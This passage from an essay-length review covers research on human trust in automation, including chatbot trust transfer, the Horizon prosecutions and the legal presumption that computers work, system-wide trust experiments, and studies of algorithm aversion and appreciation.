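The Oklahoma students who looked for camouflaged soldiers are better evidence because they rated an automated aid as trustworthy before they saw it work. Those experiments were published in 2003, a year before the Maryland diaries in which students reported losing half their computer time. The comparison proves little because the two groups were different people. Still, if crashing computers made people wary of every new machine, the Oklahoma students should have been wary too.

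A strict version of the schema implies that one error is enough to destroy the belief that machines are perfect. If so, nobody who has used a personal computer should still hold that belief. It can survive only if people judge each new system separately, or if they do not count a crash as the kind of error that matters.

The second possibility would let the same person hold both expectations. Office software mostly fails visibly. A spreadsheet may freeze, but it almost always adds correctly. A bookkeeper whose spreadsheet crashes once a week has good reason to save often but little reason to check the addition. Both expectations are accurate because they concern different things the program does.

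Both beliefs would mislead the bookkeeper if applied to a chatbot. A chatbot can run all day without crashing and still give wrong answers in the same confident prose as right ones. Years of using ordinary software would have taught the bookkeeper to watch for crashes rather than wrong answers.

The diaries are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Of the 185 episodes in 2021, 60 involved slow, frozen or crashed systems, while 14 involved corrupted or unsatisfactory contents. But people would not have recorded a wrong total they didn't notice, so these studies probably undercount the failures that should make people check a machine's output.

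### Blaming oneself, the network or the program

A failure lowers trust in a program only if the user thinks the program caused it, and the cause is often hard to know. Ceaparu and colleagues list several causes: faults in hardware, software and networks, bad interactions between components from different manufacturers, and users who lack training or won't read instructions. When a whole system crashed, some participants named every open program as the source.

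Suppose two users each had 20 of their last 100 tasks on an old program go wrong. One blames the program for all 20 failures and thinks it is 80% reliable. The other blames herself for eight and the network for another eight. She leaves those 16 out and counts 80 successes in the remaining 84 tasks, or 95%. If both then try an AI assistant and expect it to be as reliable as the old program, their initial estimates of its reliability will differ by 15 percentage points.

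Some people blame themselves. In the Compaq survey, one worker in six said their computer problems were normally due to their own lack of knowledge. One of Hertzum and Hornbæk's participants wrote, "Im not very good at using this package", and another eventually found a missing file that they had renamed. Self-blame can be correct, as it was for the renamed file, but it can also lead people to overlook a program's confusing design, which makes mistakes more likely.

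The kind of problem seems to affect how much trust people lose. Hertzum and Hornbæk noticed that people described slow or crashing systems as defective, but several described hard-to-use software by what it demanded of them. Crashes should therefore damage trust in software more than confusing menus do, even when the menus waste as much time.

Self-blame could push people either towards AI or away from it. In John Lee's model of the milk plant, operators used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, so people who lose confidence in their own work should be more willing to hand it over to automation. Hertzum and Hornbæk speculate that repeated frustration has the opposite effect on people who already doubt their ability with computers, making them hesitate, avoid computers or depend on colleagues and relatives for help. Lee's model concerns people's confidence in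 doing a task themselves, such as the accounts, whereas Hertzum and Hornbæk are describing confidence in using a computer.

Familiar failures may also stop affecting what people do. In the 2004 diaries, people most often handled a problem with a solution they already knew because it had happened before. In 2021, people expected only 21% of episodes to change how they later used their computers, though they answered that question for just 107 of the 185 episodes. Operators' trust in the milk plant also recovered during a continuing fault once they had learned to work around it. But people may keep using a computer they distrust because they have a job to do and no other computer to use.

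### From one chatbot to another

None of this shows that bad software lowers trust in AI. Law, van As and Følstad provide more direct evidence in *Effects of Prior Experience, Gender, and Age on Trust*, a chatbot study led from Durham University. They looked for halo and horn effects. In a halo effect, a good impression of one thing improves people's opinion of another, and in a horn effect a bad impression worsens it.

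The researchers built six versions of a customer-service chatbot for a fictional bank and randomly assigned each of 251 people to use one. Each person had to find out the interest rate on a loan, learn how to apply for one and arrange to see an adviser. Three versions had a human name, a picture and a chatty style, and the other three did not. In each group of three, one version worked throughout, one misunderstood a request but recovered when the user rephrased it, and one misunderstood and never recovered.

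Afterwards, people rated their overall trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7 and answered questions about the customer-service chatbots they had used before. Their trust varied greatly with their past satisfaction:

| Satisfaction with earlier chatbots | People | Average trust in the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 3.28 |
| Middle | 74 | 4.32 |
| High | 86 | 5.41 |

The gap between the top and bottom groups is more than two points on a scale that spans six points. How often people had used chatbots made no significant difference, so the quality of their experience seems to have mattered more than the amount. Age and gender had no significant effect on overall trust either.

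Taken at face value, this is a large c, the coefficient for experience with other systems. But nobody assigned people to good or bad chatbots in the past. Some people may rate everything generously, in which case they would report both high satisfaction with old chatbots and high trust in the new one, even if neither caused the other. Another weakness, which Law and colleagues acknowledge, is that people described their earlier chatbots after using the test one, so a good or bad chat could have affected their memories.

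There was much less carry-over in the part of the study that used random assignment. The staged failure sharply reduced trust in the chatbot's help with the task where it happened. Among women who used the humanlike version, average trust on that task was 1.45 when the chatbot never recovered, compared with 5.77 when it worked. But on the next task, trust was back to 5.22, not far below the 5.74 among women whose chatbot had never failed. Law and colleagues conclude that the damage did not spill over. In their comparison of men and women, the staged failure also had no significant effect on overall trust.

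These results are compatible. One failure followed by a success in a session of about six minutes is weak evidence about a chatbot, whereas dissatisfaction with earlier chatbots may reflect years of use. Alternatively, the apparent effect of past satisfaction may come mostly from people's rating habits. The study cannot distinguish these explanations.

It also covers only the transfer of trust from some customer-service chatbots to another of the same kind. Many such bots match a customer's message to one of a set of expected requests and, if nothing fits, ask the customer to rephrase. A chatbot built on a large language model writes its own answer, so it is less likely to get stuck and more likely to make something up. Yet people use both by typing in a box, and according to Stewart's theory of trust transfer, those who see the two as similar should carry trust or distrust from one to the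 other. Their experience of the older kind getting stuck is still poor evidence about a chatbot that works differently.

The theory also gives reason to expect carry-over from voice assistants, because people address them in ordinary sentences too. Someone who has often had to repeat a request to a smart speaker may expect an AI system to misunderstand them as well. The banking study did not test this prediction, as it included no questions about voice assistants.

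Law and colleagues propose that a chatbot could begin by asking customers whether they have talked to one before, then adapt what it tells them. This might help if their experience with earlier chatbots is misleading. But if the new chatbot fails in the same ways, reassuring them would only replace well-founded doubt with too much trust.

The question about the clerk with the bad expense program is harder to answer than the banking study's, because it concerns carry-over from ordinary software to AI. Answering it would take a randomised experiment of the kind needed to estimate c, with everyday software as the first system. Neither the frustration diaries nor the banking study was such an experiment, and Law and colleagues knew of little research on halo or horn effects in trust across computing products. Experiments on devices in a single cockpit, or on one AI system after another, come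 closer to this design, but they test different faults from those of everyday programs.

### When courts presumed that the computer was right

Learning to distrust software is of little use to people if nobody else believes them. Subpostmasters, who run local branches of the British Post Office, had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The system was faulty, but the Post Office denied this for years, as the technology news site DIGIT recounts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

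There had been only 90 convictions in the 11 years before that, mostly after Horizon came into use in 1996. The yearly rate rose more than sixfold. Such a jump after a new computer system arrived could have prompted questions about the system as well as the subpostmasters. Parliament finally quashed the convictions in May 2024.

The law had made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history for England and Wales. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party using a computer's statement in court first had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Since 2000, courts have presumed that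 a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the party relying on the software must then prove that it worked. But the subpostmasters could not show that there might be a fault, as the academics of Probable Futures told the ministry. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti explained that this is difficult because flaws can be hidden and a lone defendant cannot look inside the "black box".

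The legal rule resembles the perfect automation schema, but it does not show that judges believed machines were perfect. A presumption determines which side has to prove a point, and this one also has a practical purpose. Computer evidence appears in many prosecutions, including those for driving offences, and proving every time that the computer worked could slow the courts down.

Even a sensible belief that a computer usually works can mislead a court. In an invented example, a system produces 500,000 weekly branch accounts a year and gets 99.99% of them right. If every error appears as missing money, the system reports 50 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters steal money in another 50 cases, half of all the shortfalls are the computer's fault, and a reported shortfall alone gives only a 50% chance that a particular subpostmaster is a thief.

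How far the presumption caused the Horizon convictions is in dispute. In a statement quoted by the computing institute BCS, the ministry attributed them to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which prevented subpostmasters from challenging the system. Those failures mattered so much partly because the presumption left defendants to find the fault. Horizon was not the first case to raise doubts about the presumption. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, traces his research against it to an earlier dispute between a customer and the bank Halifax, in which the presumption came up in the closing speeches.

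The ministry asked for evidence on the rule in January 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, and leaving out material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the proposal. In March she made a milder one, under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

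In the March debate, according to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister about stricter rules abroad. France, for example, requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output. He said criminal courts in those countries were still functioning. Lord Keen, speaking for the opposition, said Horizon and the growing use of AI had made clear the need to remove the presumption.

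Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister meant to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead of a new law. One objection in the debate was that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her second proposal on 10 March 2026, with the presumption still in force.

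## 2010–2023: when one faulty device lowers trust in the others

Cockpits and modern cars contain many automatic devices, and a fault in one may affect how much people trust the others. If a car's parking sensor beeps at an empty space, the driver might distrust only the sensor, or might start to doubt the whole car, including the brakes. Most early experiments could not show which reaction people have because they gave each person only one aid. Around 2009, researchers began to test people with several aids at once.

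If the driver doubts only the sensor, psychologists call this component-specific trust. System-wide trust means treating several independent devices as one, so that a fault in one lowers trust in all. These are the two ends of a scale, and a simple formula describes the range between them:

expected reliability of a device = (1 − s) × its own record + s × the average record of all the devices

Here s ranges from 0, for purely component-specific trust, to 1, for purely system-wide trust. Suppose one device is always right and another is right 75% of the time. A person with an s of 0 expects exactly that. A person with an s of 1 expects 87.5% from both, and a person with an s of 0.5 expects about 94% from the good device and 81% from the bad one. The higher s is, the more a person undertrusts the good device and overtrusts the bad one. A higher s also means a smaller b, the effect of a device's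 own reliability on trust in it, and a larger c, the effect of its neighbours' reliability.

### Gauges in a simulated cockpit

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people follow a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid whose advice people could accept or ignore. In their 2010 version, the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition. People combined their experience of both aids into one overall estimate instead of judging each separately, so a poor aid lowered their trust in a perfect one.

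Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that with only two gauges, the bad aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the flying task and made the bad aid miss faults instead of raising false alarms. Trust in the perfect aids still fell.

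*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) describes a four-gauge task with aids that were right 70% or 100% of the time. People did better overall when they had information and feedback about the aids, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark also published the experiment as a journal article. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. The faulty aid's errors made people depend less on the perfect ones, both when those aids reported a fault and when they stayed silent. False alarms reduced this dependence more than misses did, much as they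 do with a single aid.

Trust in each good aid may have fallen only slightly. If people averaged the reliability of the eight aids, they would expect each to be right 96% of the time. They would then underrate a perfect aid by four points and overrate the faulty one by 26.

Even a small loss of trust in a reliable aid is hard to justify after it has given a long run of correct answers. But people can notice such a run only if they keep a separate record for each aid. That is hard with eight gauges, and one overall estimate is easier to remember.

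*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) cites a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller (2011) in which people who took this shortcut and adopted system-wide trust did worse with every device, whatever its reliability. It also cites an experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) that gave people feedback on every device. The feedback stopped people from trusting all the devices equally, but one bad device still lowered trust in the good ones, which put these people somewhere between system-wide trust and judging each device separately.

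### Passengers who imagined a fault

Passengers see even less of how each device performs than operators do. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, an alarm sounds and the oxygen masks drop. The pilot then explains that the system that operates the masks has failed and there is no emergency. In the other version, nothing goes wrong. On a scale from −3 to +3, everyone rated their trust in the mask system, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the video screens on the seats.

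People who read about the failure trusted all the devices less. Their trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as far as their trust in the masks. The test for whether the fall differed between devices narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066), so the true difference could be larger than it looked.

American participants distinguished more between devices. Rice and colleagues gave 94 of them the same story and another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full. The second group rated the fuel light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. Distrust spread in both groups, but trust fell much more for some devices than for others.

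In *System Wide Trust* (2016), Mehta and Rice tested whether distrust would also spread to people. They gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 participants, half from India and half from the United States, and added five people to the list: the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Trust fell in both the four devices that had not failed and the people.

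In *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?* (2019), Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues reversed the story for 400 participants from the same two countries. This time the plane descends unexpectedly, and the pilot admits to a mistake. Participants' trust in the plane's devices fell as well, although the pilot's mistake could have made machines seem safer than pilots.

The table shows the correlation between reading about a failure and trust in everything that had not failed. Zero would mean the failure made no difference, and a more negative number means a bigger drop in trust relative to the spread of people's ratings.

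| What failed | Participants | Trust in devices | Trust in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks | American | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Oxygen masks | Indian | −0.35 | −0.32 |
| Pilot | American | −0.48 | −0.55 |
| Pilot | Indian | −0.26 | −0.36 |

In every row, distrust spread slightly more among machines or among people than from one group to the other, but most of it still reached the other group. These passengers seem to have judged the flight as a whole more than they judged machines or people as a class.

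Emotion may explain part of this. In both of the studies that included people, participants who read about a failure felt worse about the situation, and those feelings accounted statistically for most or all of the fall in trust. Of about a dozen characteristics that Rice and colleagues tested, including age, education and fear of flying, only how negatively people felt when automated devices fail predicted how far distrust spread. That analysis used only the 50 or 60 people in each failure group. Researchers also measured feelings and trust in the same sitting, and someone who has just stopped trusting a plane is likely to feel bad about it, so the loss of trust could have caused the negative feelings.

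All these participants were reacting to a short story, and some may never have flown. The story's only notable event was the failure, which may have encouraged them to lower all their ratings. They also had nothing to lose and no decision to make, whereas people in the gauge experiments had to act on the aids' advice. Rice and colleagues expect real behaviour to match the ratings, because system-wide trust was first observed in behaviour. But the gauge operators had some experience of each aid, while the passengers had no experience of the landing gear.

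That lack of evidence makes the passengers' distrust easier to defend. Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical to assume that the failed device is related to the others, but one airline maintains them all. Suppose one plane in 100 is badly maintained, and a badly maintained plane is 50 times as likely as a well-maintained one to drop its masks by mistake. After a false deployment, the chance that the plane is badly maintained rises from 1% to about 34%. It is then reasonable for a passenger to doubt the landing gear or the maintenance manager. Trust in the masks should still fall more than trust in the other devices, because the masks are known to have failed.

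### One voice or four in a smart home

Lopez and colleagues tried to keep distrust from spreading by making devices seem like separate individuals. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of an imaginary house, using a mock phone app. For each room, students could adjust the lights with a slider or let a voice assistant do it. The assistant made no mistakes in the first 12 rounds. In the next 48, it set the living-room lights correctly 60% of the time and still made no mistakes in the other three rooms. Half the students heard one voice for the whole house, and the rest heard a different named voice for each room.

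The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each stage. The table also shows how often they used the assistant instead of the slider.

| | One voice, before the fault | One voice, after | Four voices, before the fault | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust, other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
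| Use, other rooms (average) | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room, as Lopez and colleagues had predicted. With one voice, trust changed in the other rooms too, but it rose there. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because trust in those rooms changed although their reliability had not. The opposite happened with the gauges, where a bad aid made good ones look worse. Distrust did not spread even with one voice, so the experiment can't show that extra voices would contain it.

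Lopez and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that students were correcting an early rating that was far too low for a flawless system. If so, one voice gave the better result. After the fault, students who heard one voice trusted the good rooms 44 points more than the living room, compared with 18 points among those who heard four. Trust ratings are not estimates of reliability, but the gap with one voice was closer to the actual 40-point difference in reliability. The number of voices made no significant difference to how often students used the assistant.

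Students' distrust may not have spread beyond the living room because they could easily tell where the fault was, as the assistant named the room whenever it failed. They also worked at their own pace and were very confident that they could set the lights by hand. Lopez and colleagues note that experiments in which distrust spreads often involve time limits, a difficult task or a second task, any of which makes it harder for people to judge each device separately.

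### What people count as one system

Distrust of one faulty device seems to spread to others even when they look different. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and others (2018) in which people identified targets with the help of four drones. For half the participants, the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. Distrust spread in both groups, perhaps because all the drones were still machines doing the same job.

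Distrust may spread less between devices that do different jobs. In a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, participants supervised three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. When a task involving animals became less reliable, trust fell only for that task. However, coding problems with another task, which involved dials, compromised the findings, so this is only weak evidence.

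The milk-plant experiments fit the same explanation. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another of its functions, but not to an independent component in the same plant. In Lee and Moray's version, one of three subsystems occasionally failed, and operators could lose trust in it without losing trust in the other two, which worked perfectly.

Similar function cannot fully explain why distrust spreads between devices, because oxygen masks and landing gear do very different jobs. Stewart's theory of trust transfer suggests that it may also spread between things people see as interacting. The gauges were similar, while the parts of an aircraft are connected through the airline that runs and maintains them. Either similarity or such a connection may be enough to make people treat separate devices as one system. People might even treat all algorithms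 this way, whoever made them, a possibility that other researchers began to test in 2022.

Experience may make people less likely to let one faulty device lower their trust in others. The milk-plant operators worked over several days, while most participants in later experiments had less than an hour with their devices. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Lyons and colleagues in which experienced fighter pilots also judged good and bad machines separately. Thirteen pilots flew six missions in a realistic simulator, monitoring four drones each time and choosing one for a strike. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly, and giving the drones different names and abilities made no difference. With only 13 pilots, though, the researchers could easily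 have missed a modest effect.

These comparisons cannot separate the possible causes. The milk-plant operators had more practice than the people who watched gauges, but their subsystems were also less alike. The fighter pilots had both expertise and a more realistic task. To find out which factor matters most, researchers would have to vary practice, similarity and workload separately within one experiment.

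Trusting other devices less after one fails is sometimes right, such as when two gauges share a sensor. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works. If one subsystem fails, an operator there may do best to stop using all of them, even if the others still work.

Rice and colleagues therefore recommend teaching operators which devices depend on one another and which do not. This teaching may not be enough, since people in the four-gauge task still grouped the aids together after learning about them. Operators would probably also need to practise with each device and see the results.

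## 2015–2024: rejecting and preferring the advice of algorithms

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often make better forecasts than experts. A formula might use a student's test scores and past grades to predict how well the student will do next year. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of forecasts about health and behaviour and found that formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average. Many professionals still preferred their own judgment.

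Two well-known papers examined how people respond to such formulas, which researchers call algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) described people who choose human judgment over an algorithm that performs better, typically after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) described people who give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Differences between the experiments explain much of the apparent conflict between these results.

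### Watching a model make mistakes

In their first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to play admissions officers at a business school. Participants saw facts about real past students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted the ranks from the same data.

The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

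The model was the better choice for every group. Its forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for people's forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it. The test statistics imply that seeing both sets of forecasts cut the share who chose the model by about 40 percentage points, compared with people who had not seen it perform. People who saw only their own mistakes did not become significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

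The result held in other settings, though the drop was smaller. In two online experiments, people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's average error was about half theirs, but seeing both perform still cut the share who chose the model by about 13 percentage points in one experiment and 16 in the other. In another experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts of the students' success and a stranger's, and the drop was about 24 points.

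Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model outperform the human, so few had been misled by a run in which the model happened to do worse. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even the people who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had not seen its forecasts.

Watching the model made people's expectations of it more accurate. The table shows the success rates people expected in the first student experiment and the larger airline experiment. Success meant placing a student within 5 percentiles of their true position or getting a state's rank exactly right.

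| What people had seen | Students: model | Students: self | Airlines: model | Airlines: self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% | 61% | 33% |
| Own forecasts | 48% | 27% | 50% | 17% |
| Model's forecasts | 28% | 33% | 30% | 18% |
| Both | 37% | 32% | 32% | 17% |
| Actual success rate | 18% | 14% | 12% | 4% |

People who had seen no results greatly overestimated the model, while those who had watched it judged it more accurately. But the right bet depends on whether the model or the person is more accurate. In the student task, people who watched only the model lowered their opinion of it more than their opinion of themselves, and ended up expecting more of themselves than of the model. People can therefore become better at judging a system's reliability and still make the wrong choice about whether to rely on it.

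Some people made the wrong choice even though they compared the model and the human correctly. Those who saw both expected the model to succeed slightly more often in the student task and nearly twice as often in the airline task, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Most people bet on the model only if they had more confidence in it than in the human, and those equally confident in both usually chose the human. Everyone answered the questions about expectations and confidence after choosing, so some answers may have been attempts to justify the choice.

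Self-confidence affected people's choices here, as it had in the milk plant. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the correct answer instead of 5, people felt more confident in their own forecasts and fewer chose the model, although their confidence in the model did not change.

### How far advice moves an estimate

A choice between oneself and a model is all or nothing, but people can follow most advice part of the way. Logg and colleagues therefore used a measure called weight on advice:

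weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 160, and settles on 146. The estimate has moved 6 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 30%. Its weight would be 0% if the person ignored it and 100% if they adopted it.

People usually give advice too little weight. If the adviser is one randomly chosen person, averaging the adviser's guess with one's own generally gives the best result, which means giving the advice a weight of 50%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 32% for advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality.

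Logg and her colleagues gave all the participants in an experiment the same advice, an average of other people's estimates. They told some that the advice came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "people" | Weight on "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% |
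| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predict whether one person will find another attractive | 286 | 26% | 38% |

The result surprised specialists. Logg and her colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

Even so, people did not rely on the algorithm enough. In another experiment, 671 people received advice either from one random person or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. They should have given one person's guess a weight of 50% and the combined estimate nearly 100%. They gave them 24% and 34%, so the algorithm's advice received only 10 points more weight, when it should have received about 50 more.

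### Professionals who discounted the advice

In another experiment, Logg and her colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017.

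The public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals heavily discounted both. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public's were more accurate when it came from an algorithm, because the professionals had made less use of good advice.

This doesn't prove that professionals are generally wrong to ignore algorithms. The comparison of accuracy rests on three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. The advised probability of sanctions was 12%, but a government imposed them days before the deadline. An expert with better information would have been right to ignore that advice. Also, not all the professionals were experienced forecasters. When asked how often they made forecasts at work, they averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.3 for the public.

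*Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) reviews evidence that clinicians, too, often prefer their own judgment to statistical algorithms. Kostopoulou connects this with a general habit of giving one's own opinion more weight than advice. If so, a doctor who ignores an algorithm may simply be very confident in their own judgment, and might ignore a colleague too.

### Why the experiments disagree

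The most important difference is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants received advice without any record of the adviser's accuracy. Dietvorst's participants without such a record also chose the model at least as often as they chose a human, and the aversion appeared among those who had seen the model perform. Similarly, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that algorithm appreciation declines as people get clearer information about the adviser's performance.

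People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and her colleagues borrowed the airline task but showed nobody the model's results. 88% of people chose the model over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. They had about the same confidence in the model in both cases, but more confidence in themselves than in a stranger.

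People's trust in algorithms also depends somewhat on the subject of the advice. In an experiment in *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022), people rated whom they would trust more, from 0 for a human to 100 for an algorithm. The average rating was 34 for recommending a medical treatment, which seems to have an objective answer, and 26 for judging someone's personality, which seems more subjective.

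But this cannot explain why Logg's participants preferred an algorithm's advice about songs and romantic attraction. A more likely reason is that Logg and her colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants, whereas Reich and colleagues compared it with a doctor or a psychologist. Someone who prefers a doctor to an algorithm may do so because the doctor has medical training, not because the doctor is human. Logg and her colleagues raised the same problem with earlier studies that had used experts.

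People don't always use an algorithm's advice less as they gain experience with it. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), about 56% of people initially adopted a human adviser's recommendations and 58% adopted an algorithm's. By the seventh day, the algorithm's adoption rate was 16 percentage points higher than the human's. The participants came from an online job site and may have been more comfortable with technology than most people.

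### Algorithms that can learn

People lose more trust after an error if they expect it to happen again. Dietvorst's participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right about that model, which used a fixed formula, but they would be wrong about an algorithm that its makers keep retraining.

Seeing an algorithm improve can make people more willing to rely on it. In an experiment by Berger and colleagues (2021), which Reich and colleagues describe, people imagined working in a call centre and forecast the number of incoming calls. They relied more on an algorithm after watching it get better over successive trials.

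Reich and colleagues tested whether just describing an algorithm's improvement would make people trust it more. They told people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personalities correctly 80% of the time. People trusted the psychologist slightly more (an average of 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the algorithm) and thought the psychologist was more capable of learning from mistakes. In a second experiment, some people also read that the success rate had been 60% over the first three months and 70% over the first six before reaching 80% for the year. This raised trust in the algorithm from 4.5 to 5.0 but made no difference to trust in the psychologist.

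People's choices changed as well. Another 300 people chose between a psychologist's evaluation and an algorithm's, with a chance of a bonus if they picked the accurate one:

| What people read about the algorithm | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| 80% correct | 51% |
| 60%, then 70%, then 80% correct | 66% |

The last row may not show an effect of learning alone. If the algorithm was right 70% of the time over the first six months and 80% over the whole year, it must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half, assuming a steady workload. People who preferred it may have noticed that its recent accuracy was above 80%. An experiment on choosing art avoids this problem because it gave separate figures for each year. People leaned further towards an algorithm whose success rate had risen from 55% to 60% to 65% than towards one they knew only as 65% successful,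 although on average they still preferred a human curator.

The middle row of the table seems to contradict Dietvorst's result, because learning that the algorithm made mistakes nearly doubled the share of people who chose it. Different expectations may explain this. Dietvorst's participants expected the model to succeed far more often than it did, so its record disappointed them. Reich's participants may have expected an algorithm that judges personality to be right less than 80% of the time, so its record may have been better than they expected. If so, both groups adjusted their expectations towards the algorithm's actual performance. But Reich and colleagues did not ask what people expected, and reading a summary percentage may also affect people differently from watching mistakes happen one by one.

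The word "learning" also affects whether people use an algorithm. In one of Reich's experiments, people could judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to an algorithm. When the researchers called it a "machine learning algorithm", 67% chose to use it, compared with 44% when they called it just an "algorithm". *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports that a "learning" label also increased use in five experiments on financial and medical tasks, with 1,167 people in total. The label had a larger effect once the advice was accurate enough. In the equation from the first section, it seems to have raised b, the effect of reliability, as well as the constant a.

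### The name of the system

The name given to a system can also change how people react to its errors. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) asked 286 people to forecast students' grades over 12 rounds with the help of a computer system, which they described to half the people as a rule-based "algorithmic" system and to the other half as a self-learning "AI" system. The system gave both groups the same forecasts, which were nearly perfect for five rounds, wrong by more than 20% in the sixth and nearly perfect again afterwards.

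After the error, people who thought they were using AI had 67% confidence in its forecasts on average, compared with 57% for the "algorithmic" system. Their confidence also recovered faster, by about 2.4 points per round compared with 1.6. People thought the "algorithmic" system was more likely to repeat the error, which would explain why they forgave it less.

The gap was smaller when 657 other people predicted share and cryptocurrency prices (67% for "AI" and 63% for "algorithmic"). Candrian and Scherer concluded that the name made no difference for cryptocurrencies, where errors are easier to excuse because prices are hard to predict. This conclusion is uncertain, because their test of whether the name's effect differed between the two tasks was not significant.

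These experiments changed the system's description along with its name, so they can't show how much effect the label "AI" has on its own. The system performed the same for both groups, so its performance doesn't explain the extra forgiveness. That forgiveness would be justified if the system really did learn from the error. But a company that sells a fixed formula as AI would get the same forgiveness, even though the formula doesn't learn.

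### What the meta-analyses found

Researchers have since pooled hundreds of these comparisons in meta-analyses. They usually express the difference between responses to AI and to humans in standard deviations, a measure called *d*. A positive *d* means people preferred AI.

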